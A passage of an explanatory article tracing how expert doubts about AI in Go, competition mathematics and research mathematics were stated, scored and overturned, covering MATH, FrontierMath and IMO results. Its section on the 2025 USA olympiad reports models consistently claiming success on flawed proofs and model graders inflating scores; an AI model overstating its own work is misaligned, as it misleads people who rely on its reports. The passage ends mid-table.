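# How expert opinion on AI in mathematics and programming moved from doubt to acceptance

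## How expert doubts about AI are recorded and tested

In 2021 the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems failed most problems from school mathematics competitions and could at best write short pieces of code. By the autumn of 2026 AI systems had settled research problems that had been open for decades, and they had changed the daily work of many software engineers. Many specialists had expected these developments to take far longer or not to happen at all. Mathematicians, programmers, AI researchers and professional forecasters had put their doubts on record. Some gave dates and probabilities, and a few bet money. Several later explained in public where they had gone wrong.

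Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Sydney, is a recent example. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the notes to a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson admits to having predicted only two years earlier that mathematicians would not get useful answers from a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). As late as May 2026, Williamson was preparing slides to persuade colleagues that such models could sometimes help with research. The notes give the prediction from memory, without an exact date or an agreed test, so nobody can work out how wrong it was.

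### Four kinds of doubt

The record of expert doubt is clearer for the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. That July, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* explained why Go would be much harder for computers. People who say that AI "cannot" do something may mean any of four things, and people made all four claims about Go.

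Some researchers held that a computer would never beat the top players. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, and because it concerns performance, a single success at any date refutes it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument instead concerns whether a program that gives the right answers thereby understands anything, which no score in a game or an examination could settle.

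A narrower claim is that current methods cannot do the task. "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go," David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the day, told The New York Times. The arithmetic supported him. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking 14 moves ahead in Go, even after discarding most of the branches, left some 10¹⁶ positions. Deep Blue examined about 2 × 10⁸ positions a second, so it would have needed 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year and a half, for a single move. The search would not have helped much anyway, because nobody had a simple formula for who was ahead. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but in Go one stone can turn a large territory over to the other side.

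This reasoning was correct, but AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that eventually won, used a different method. DeepMind trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings) on about 30 million moves from human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The networks proposed a few plausible moves and estimated which side was ahead. Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, noted that AlphaGo analysed orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue had. A doubt about existing methods can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to when AI will succeed, because it gives no information about methods that haven't been invented yet.

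Another kind of doubt is the claim that success will take many years, and the best-known example comes from the same article. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," said Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and perhaps longer. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. This second remark, about the programs of the time, was fair: a year later, very strong players could still win after giving a program a head start of 25 to 30 stones. But a remark about current programs applies only until the next one appears. Predicting that a strong program is a century away also requires an estimate of how fast programs improve, and Hut's remarks don't include one.

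### What makes a doubt testable

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that had definite rules, because the question's terms were too loose. A capability forecast, which is a prediction that AI will or will not be able to do a task by a certain date, needs similar precision. It must state the task, the date, and a resolution criterion, which is a test fixed in advance to decide whether the forecast came true. It should also give a probability.

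Hut's remark describes the task only roughly, since it doesn't specify which humans the computer must beat. Read strictly, it is consistent with any outcome, including a win after nineteen years, because Hut used the word "may". But he conceded the error when the reporter returned to the subject in *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016), which the Deccan Herald reprinted. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he said. This is a reversal, a documented change of mind by an expert who had doubted that AI could do a task, or could do it soon.

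Tests of a doubt tend to have better terms when money is at stake. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to Go programs that could beat trainee professionals. The prize grew as the program's head start shrank, up to more than a million US dollars for a win on level terms. According to Diamond, nobody won the top prize, and programs collected only the prizes for head starts of 11 stones or more before the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament. Unlike a yes-or-no bet, the sliding scale showed how far short the programs fell. The 1997 article described the top prize as one for beating a human champion, but a trainee is a much easier opponent, and that difference could decide a bet. John Tromp, a strong amateur, beat the program Zen in a $1,000 best-of-five challenge at the end of 2010, then lost the rematch heavily in early 2012.

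The probability matters because the same expression of doubt can fit many different probabilities. The Korean professional Hajin Lee had seen AlphaGo's first games against a professional but, in Diamond's insert, still doubted that it was strong enough for the world's top players. Elsewhere, Lee gave AlphaGo an even chance against one of them. Both statements can be sincere, but only the even chance can be scored for accuracy.

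The usual score is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the score is (p − o)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that in January 2015 one forecaster gave a 10% chance, and another 60%, that a program would beat a top professional at Go on level terms by the end of 2016. Because a program did, the first forecaster scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If no program had, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

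Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

A single bad score proves little, though. A forecaster who says 10% on ten questions should expect about one of the events to happen. If one does, the average score is 0.09, which is good. If five do, the average is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Even an average can mislead when the questions are about AI, because they are not independent. If progress in general is faster than a forecaster assumed, many answers will be wrong together, and ten misses may come from one mistaken assumption.

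### Lag and mastery

Lag is the time between the date an expert expressed doubt and the date AI passed the test in question. Hut's doubt is dated 29 July 1997. AlphaGo clinched its five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, on 12 March 2016, and the match ended 4–1 three days later.

| Who doubted | What they expected | Win over Lee Sedol | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
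| Piet Hut, July 1997 | perhaps a hundred years or more | March 2016 | 18 years 7 months |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014 | "maybe ten years" | March 2016 | about 2 years |
| Hajin Lee, winter 2015–16 | doubtful against top professionals | March 2016 | a few months at most |

The shrinking lags do not show that the later doubters were worse judges, because all three rows end on the same day and whoever spoke last was bound to have the shortest lag. The size of an error also depends on what the person expected, and Hajin Lee, who had given even odds, was hardly wrong. The examples are also a biased sample, since people retell doubts that are proved wrong within months but mostly not those that hold up for years. Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

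The end date of Hut's lag depends on the test chosen. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. But "mastered" should be used only with a named test, and it means that AI matches or beats leading human specialists on that test. Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks and Lee Sedol the highest, so only the win over Lee meets that standard. If the test is beating the world's top-ranked player, the end date moves to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0, and the lag grows to almost 19 years and 10 months.

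Mastering a test is also weak evidence of ability outside it. The 1997 article had proposed that a computer's victory over a Go champion would show AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 its author no longer thought so, and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not apply its skill even to a similar game with different rules. The article seems to have made two claims, one about when a program would win and one about what the win would mean. The match settled only the first, so revising the second was not necessarily moving the goalposts.

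### The systems and the tests

AlphaGo could only play Go. Most of the later cases concern language models, which are trained on text and can attempt any task that text can express. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example of Williamson's, "I've never tickled an echidna!" breaks into ten tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token assigned probability 0.89 adds about 0.12 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Further training then gets the model to answer questions and follow instructions.

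Predicting text well enough requires something like understanding it, although many people dismissed such prediction as a trick. Williamson answers them with a page from an algebraic geometry textbook in which one symbol is missing. Only a reader who has followed the proof can supply the symbol with near certainty. It is hard to know in advance how much understanding a given model will have. Developers can forecast a model's loss, because it falls in a regular way, described by scaling laws, as they add data, computing power and internal settings. Nobody has a comparable formula for which mathematical questions a model with a given loss will answer correctly, so forecasts of capability still rely heavily on judgement.

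A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, detect an error and start again, whereas earlier chatbots settled on an answer almost immediately. The first reasoning models were released to the public in late 2024. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps without a person directing each one. In practice, this differs greatly from a chatbot that only prints code, because the agent receives the error messages when it runs the code.

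Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so high that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. Benchmarks are easiest to run on checkable tasks, whose results somebody can verify reliably and with little effort. Code is often checkable because one can run it against tests, but proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are not, because an expert has to read them. First Proof, a benchmark that began in 2026, tests such proofs despite the extra work. Mathematicians contribute statements from their own unpublished work, each AI system gets one attempt, and human referees judge each solution as flawless, in need of minor or major revision, or rejected.

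A machine-checked proof does not need a referee to check its steps. The author, human or AI, writes it in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. In the Lean line `theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`, the part before `:=` states that the order of addition does not matter for whole numbers from zero up. The part after it gives the proof, here a reference to a fact already in Lean's library. If any step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof. The program cannot check that the formal statement says what the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

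### Who counts as an expert

Three groups appear in the record, and each has its own blind spot. Domain specialists, here mainly mathematicians and programmers, know what makes a task hard and can tell good work from bad, but they are used to judging people. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the Fan Hui match, played AlphaGo beforehand and lost by about 17 points. Manning rated it a strong amateur and was not convinced that it was of professional strength, because it seemed to make elementary errors, although Manning allowed that it might have been ahead and playing safe. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so when it was comfortably ahead it could make slack-looking moves that might well have been a sign of weakness in a human player.

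AI researchers see the methods and the trend in results, and those inside a company see results before anyone else. DeepMind had Manning sign a non-disclosure agreement and kept the October match secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog. For more than three months, everyone else who made a forecast about Go lacked the most relevant fact. Insiders also have an interest in how surprising their work appears. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's scientific paper, describes the feat in its abstract as "previously thought to be at least a decade away" without naming anyone who had thought so. Demis Hassabis, a co-author, gave reporters a looser figure of five or ten years, according to Science News' *Machine triumphs in strategy game*. Coulom's 2014 guess shows that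 at least one leading Go programmer did hold such a view.

The third group is professional forecasters, in particular superforecasters, who are selected for their unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments. They are used to stating probabilities and having them scored. Few of them can judge a proof or a large program, so they depend on public information. One reason to consult them anyway is that experts in a field may be poor forecasters. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions and judged experts to be generally overconfident and their estimates of AI timelines unreliable. Five cases are a small sample, but according to the paper the result was in line with earlier research on expert judgement.

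Hut, an astrophysicist who liked Go, belonged to none of these groups. Coulom had helped invent the search method used by the best Go programs of 2014, and knew the field as well as anyone. Hut predicted a hundred years and it took under nineteen, while Coulom predicted ten and it took about two, so both estimates were roughly five times too long.

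## Two mathematics benchmarks expected to last for years

In March 2021 a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The group wanted problems that students could not solve just by applying a standard school method. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. The arithmetic is trivial once the solver sees the two cases. Two yellow marbles make one pair, and two different colours chosen from four make six more, so the answer is 7.

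A program checked only each model's final answer against the reference answer. The best language model in the paper scored 6.9% and the worst 3.0%. The models were less accurate when they wrote out their steps before answering. Six university students tried a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

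The main doubt in the paper was whether making models larger would be enough. Larger language models had been doing better on almost every text task, but they improved very slowly on MATH. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable internal settings), scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. That is a gain of 1.5 percentage points for a fifteenfold increase in size, or about 1.28 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 6.9% to 40% would take 33.1 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 26 more tenfold increases, or a model with about 10³⁵ parameters. GPT-3, the largest model tested, had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the 10³⁵ figure, called it impractical, and concluded that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms. Like Fotland's remark about brute-force search in Go, this was a doubt about existing methods, and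 they gave no date or probability.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the paper's authors, later commissioned forecasts that had both. In August 2021 his research group launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on MATH, and on three other benchmarks, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Payments followed a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for reporting what they believe.

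The combined forecast of accuracy on MATH was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought these numbers were high. He had expected the problems to stay hard for some time, and was not sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

By coincidence, Google released a model called Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first question closed. It scored 50.3%, far outside the forecasters' 90% interval. The published record until then was 6.9%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic.

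Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on scientific preprints and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that the usual cleaning of web text often removed. This raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which added almost 17 points. Correct solutions tend to agree on the answer because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

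Hendrycks and colleagues had been partly right. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, but without the extra training it did little better than GPT-2. However, the new methods took only 16 months to arrive, and they were fairly simple. A smaller Minerva, with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, reached 43.4% with voting, passing the mark that had seemed to require 10³⁵ parameters. Some of the progress had also gone unmeasured. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested an OpenAI model that was already publicly available, it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record.

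In July 2022 Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job, since the prizes were small and Hypermind's interface restricted how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. That forecast had no such restriction, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt therefore concluded that the progress had been surprising, and guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants. He had little evidence for this guess because no researchers had registered predictions in advance, but at least one had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

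A commenter on Steinhardt's review made the more specific criticism that forecasts should cover a wide range when scores are very low and people have tried only a few methods, because nobody knows much about what the next method will achieve. On Lambada, an earlier language benchmark, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour listing possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way to choose among candidate solutions, and estimating how many points each would add. They also extrapolated past progress and allowed for a slowdown. His median forecast was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, had a similar median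 of 74%, while Hypermind's was 64%. The actual score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics.

Looking back, Steinhardt found that most of the listed improvements had happened, but that the list had left out the extra data that larger models are usually trained on, which was an obvious source of improvement. He thought he had been too harsh on experts because he had judged them by informal conversations, and they did better when they wrote down numbers and had money at stake. He acknowledged that experts who volunteer a forecast may also be better informed than those who don't.

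The contest's rules also affected the result. They barred calculators because a program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer. GPT-4's score of 84.3% in August 2023 therefore did not count, because it had used a tool for running code.

Models therefore reached the score that forecasters had expected for June 2025 at least two years early, by June 2023. They reached 40%, which the 2021 paper had called impractical, just under 16 months after the paper appeared, and 50% less than 11 months after Steinhardt's remark about that score. If mastery means beating the gold medallist's 90%, it took longer, but still under five years. By 2025 models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the benchmark was saturated.

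### FrontierMath

MATH was also easy to contaminate, because its problems and solutions were on public websites and a model could have been trained on them. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 to try to prevent this. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, describes how Epoch AI paid professional mathematicians to write new problems and their solutions. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the problems private.

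The full set came to 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 300 in Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. The other 50, which Epoch AI added as Tier 4 in 2025, are at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise, according to Our World in Data (2026). The best of the first models Epoch AI tried solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Scientific American.

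Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the problems before the launch and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch AI also interviewed Tao and two other Fields medallists, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, about when AI might automate mathematical research itself. All three thought it possible in principle. Borcherds guessed it would take about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. He said that many research areas have only a dozen or so relevant papers, so a model has little to learn from. He added that mathematicians publish their successes but not their failed attempts, and that the AI systems of the time were bad at learning from an approach that had not worked.

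The interviewers mentioned reinforcement learning, a possible remedy that none of the mathematicians had raised. In this method, a model tries many chains of reasoning, and training strengthens those that succeed. OpenAI had used it for o1, its first reasoning model.

### Disputed scores

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to o1, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI independently tested the version of o3 released the following April, it scored only about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, it may have given the model more computing time, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Computing time is a plausible factor, because Epoch AI raised its own limit tenfold in November 2025 after finding that models increasingly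 reached it.

The announcement was harder to trust because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company received all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and solutions to 237 of them. It also received 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. No other developer had this access. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on problems whose solutions the company held than on the others.

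In early 2026, Epoch AI checked whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's scores. In Tiers 1–3 the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never received. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five were among the 20 that OpenAI did not have. The Tier 4 results are the better evidence, despite the small numbers, because in Tiers 1–3 OpenAI had the questions even where it lacked the solutions. Contamination could have added a few points to some scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

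Later results from other companies make it even less likely. Anthropic had no special access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported 98% on Tier 4, which would mean missing one of the 41 private problems then in that tier.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source of score |
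|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best of the first models | under 2% | – | Scientific American |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 98% | OpenAI |

The jump in scores between early 2026 and June is partly due to corrections to the benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. All the models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed much the same.

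These errors also change the meaning of an earlier estimate. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, even with many tries at each problem. To check this, it gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems the model had not solved in earlier runs, and none succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, at least one model had solved 57% of the problems by then, and 58% later needed no correction. The two figures may be close by coincidence, but some of the problems that looked too hard for AI in 2025 probably just contained errors. One public problem had an error in its statement, and several models had given the right answer to the question as written.

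Marking only the answer creates the opposite risk, that a model gets credit for a lucky guess or a pattern it noticed but could not prove. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that several mathematicians reviewed its solutions and were mostly positive, though some criticised a lack of precision. So the model was not merely guessing, but a right answer on FrontierMath is still weaker evidence than a full proof.

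Some forecasters had expected fast progress. The Metaculus crowd at one point predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 64.7%, which was much too high, since 50% was still a record in early 2026. Tao had expected the benchmark to last for several years at least. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 19 months after his prediction, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% at most 22 months after it. The second score amounts to mastery of Tier 4, because the problems come from so many branches of mathematics that hardly any specialist could solve them all.

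### From solved problems to open ones

Epoch AI had begun preparing for such high scores before they arrived. On 27 January 2026 it released a pilot of 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes this version, called Open Problems, whose answers can't leak because nobody has them. The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated in advance how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They also guessed how long the best-suited human would need for an even chance of success, from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

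Every problem needs a solution that a computer program can check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular, very rare pattern of symmetries. Checking a candidate is quick, but no known technique can find a solution, and mathematicians would regard one as a major advance. Requiring solutions that a program can check excludes much of mathematics, such as building a new theory, and Epoch AI warned that AI might be unusually good at the kinds of problem that remain.

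That was one of several caveats Epoch AI published before there were any results, so that nobody could later accuse it of changing its standards. A solution would count for less if a human had supplied the main idea, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the work, or if a company had found the answer with a month of supercomputer time.

At the launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could usually solve easier variants with known answers. They showed little promise on the actual problems, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open. Within a few months, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the "moderately interesting" problems when prompted by two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models, including ones from Google and Anthropic, could then solve the same problem at least some of the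 time.

By July 2026, AI had also solved some well-known open problems elsewhere, and in *About FrontierMath* (2026) Epoch AI had moved from asking whether AI could contribute to research to asking how often it could. Epoch AI also asked whether AI could invent new theory, since even its most impressive results so far had applied known techniques. A list of successes cannot show how often AI succeeds, because people rarely publicise failures.

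*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addressed this with a fixed set of 68 questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so an unsupported answer earns no credit, and spending is capped at $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The score is low partly because any Erdős problem that AI had solved before August was no longer open and so was excluded.

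## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO grades proofs, whereas MATH and the main FrontierMath sets grade only final answers. Each country sends up to six school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, working alone with pen and paper. Graders mark each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42, and a student who finds the right number but does not prove it gets at most 1 point.

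Medals depend on how the other students do. About the top 8% win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), full marks on four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required full marks on five. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, so the hard ones are problems 3 and 6, which even professional mathematicians sometimes fail to solve. The cut-off doesn't adjust for the fact that problems that are hard for students can be easy for a program.

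Proofs looked harder for language models than numerical answers partly because errors accumulate. Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, calculates in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) that if a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 1,000-step argument is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A model that can find and repair its own mistakes will do better. Training was also difficult, because reinforcement learning depends on knowing which attempts succeeded, and no program could reliably grade a proof written in ordinary prose.

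### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in late 2021 about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress. Yudkowsky thought large jumps were more likely and was less willing to rule things out. In one of their published conversations, Christiano also said that Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. They looked for an event to which they assigned different probabilities, and settled on an AI winning gold at the IMO.

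Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases, problem 3 counted instead.

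The stake was credibility. Yudkowsky's probability of 0.16 was twice Christiano's 0.08, so a gold medal would give someone who had trusted both men equally reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this one bit of credit. Without a gold medal, the ratio in his own favour would be only 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1, or about an eighth of a bit. Some readers thought a factor of two was far too large a change to base on one question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

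Christiano, who had competed at the IMO in 2008, at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He then went through ten past contests and considered how a very good automatic prover would do. Gold looked unlikely in four of them, tough but possible in four, and within reach in two. He thought a program could solve most geometry problems, many equations and the easiest problems on each day, and that these might be enough for gold in a lucky year. He considered a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, which often need an idea invented for that particular problem.

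So the 8% came mostly from a judgement about olympiad problems. Christiano wrote that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on automatic theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. But he said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden rather than gradual takeoff from 30% to 50%.

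The 8% estimate may not have been the typical expert view. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and put the probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him instead, though he wasn't sure.

### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean and can learn from any proof that Lean accepts, which avoids the difficulty of marking proofs. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised geometry program, solved its one problem in 19 seconds, according to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a discussion of the result.

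The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. DeepMind's staff translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, as the software developer Simon Willison recalled a year later. Even with one more point, the result would not have met Christiano's terms, because the systems had exceeded the time limit.

AlphaProof's most striking success was problem 6, which hardly any student solved. It asks for a proof that every function with one given property also has another. Students would normally establish general facts about such a function first, for instance that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof repeatedly substituted values into the given property until it had a long case-by-case proof, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. Greg Burnham, who analysed the result for Epoch AI, doubted that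 this approach would help with most interesting mathematics. AlphaProof missed problems 3 and 5, both combinatorics. Because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance had not yet happened.

### From 2 points to 35 in four months

General-purpose language models seemed a long way behind. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested six reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release in March. This contest has the same format as the IMO and is about as difficult. Each model tried each problem four times. Four graders with experience of national olympiad teams or their final selection rounds marked the anonymised solutions, two to each problem.

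The best model, DeepSeek's R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or just under 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rivalled top human competitors on contests with numerical answers, averaged 0.9. None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks. Most of the errors were faults of logic. Solutions also treated crucial steps as trivial, or generalized from a pattern in small cases without proving it. Some of these errors looked like a side effect of training on final answers, because many models put a "final answer" in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. In one case, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but then gave 2 as the final answer.

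Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but all six models consistently claimed success. Petrov and colleagues also had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 mark the solutions. Although both models were given a marking scheme and a correct proof, they inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. A developer who used such a grader to set rewards in training would have rewarded models for presenting flawed proofs as correct. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were inadequate for rigorous olympiad proofs and that existing training methods might not be enough. Like the doubt about MATH in 2021, their conclusion was about current methods and did not predict when models would succeed.

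By May, Google had reported a higher score of 49% on the same problems for Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that follows several lines of reasoning at once. The problems had been public for two months by then, so this was a less clean test than the one in March.

The 2025 IMO took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. MathArena, the project behind the March study, grades models on new contests as soon as the problems appear, which rules out contamination (*MathArena*, 2025). On the IMO problems, the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 points, short of the 19 required for bronze. xAI's Grok 4 scored 12%. The test favoured the models in one respect, because each graded attempt was the one the model itself judged best out of 32 candidates.

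On 19 July, about a day after those results appeared, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points, the cut-off for gold. Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Deep Think on 21 July. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that 67 of the 630 students won gold.

| Date | System | Contest | Points out of 42 | Conditions |
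|---|---|---|---|---|
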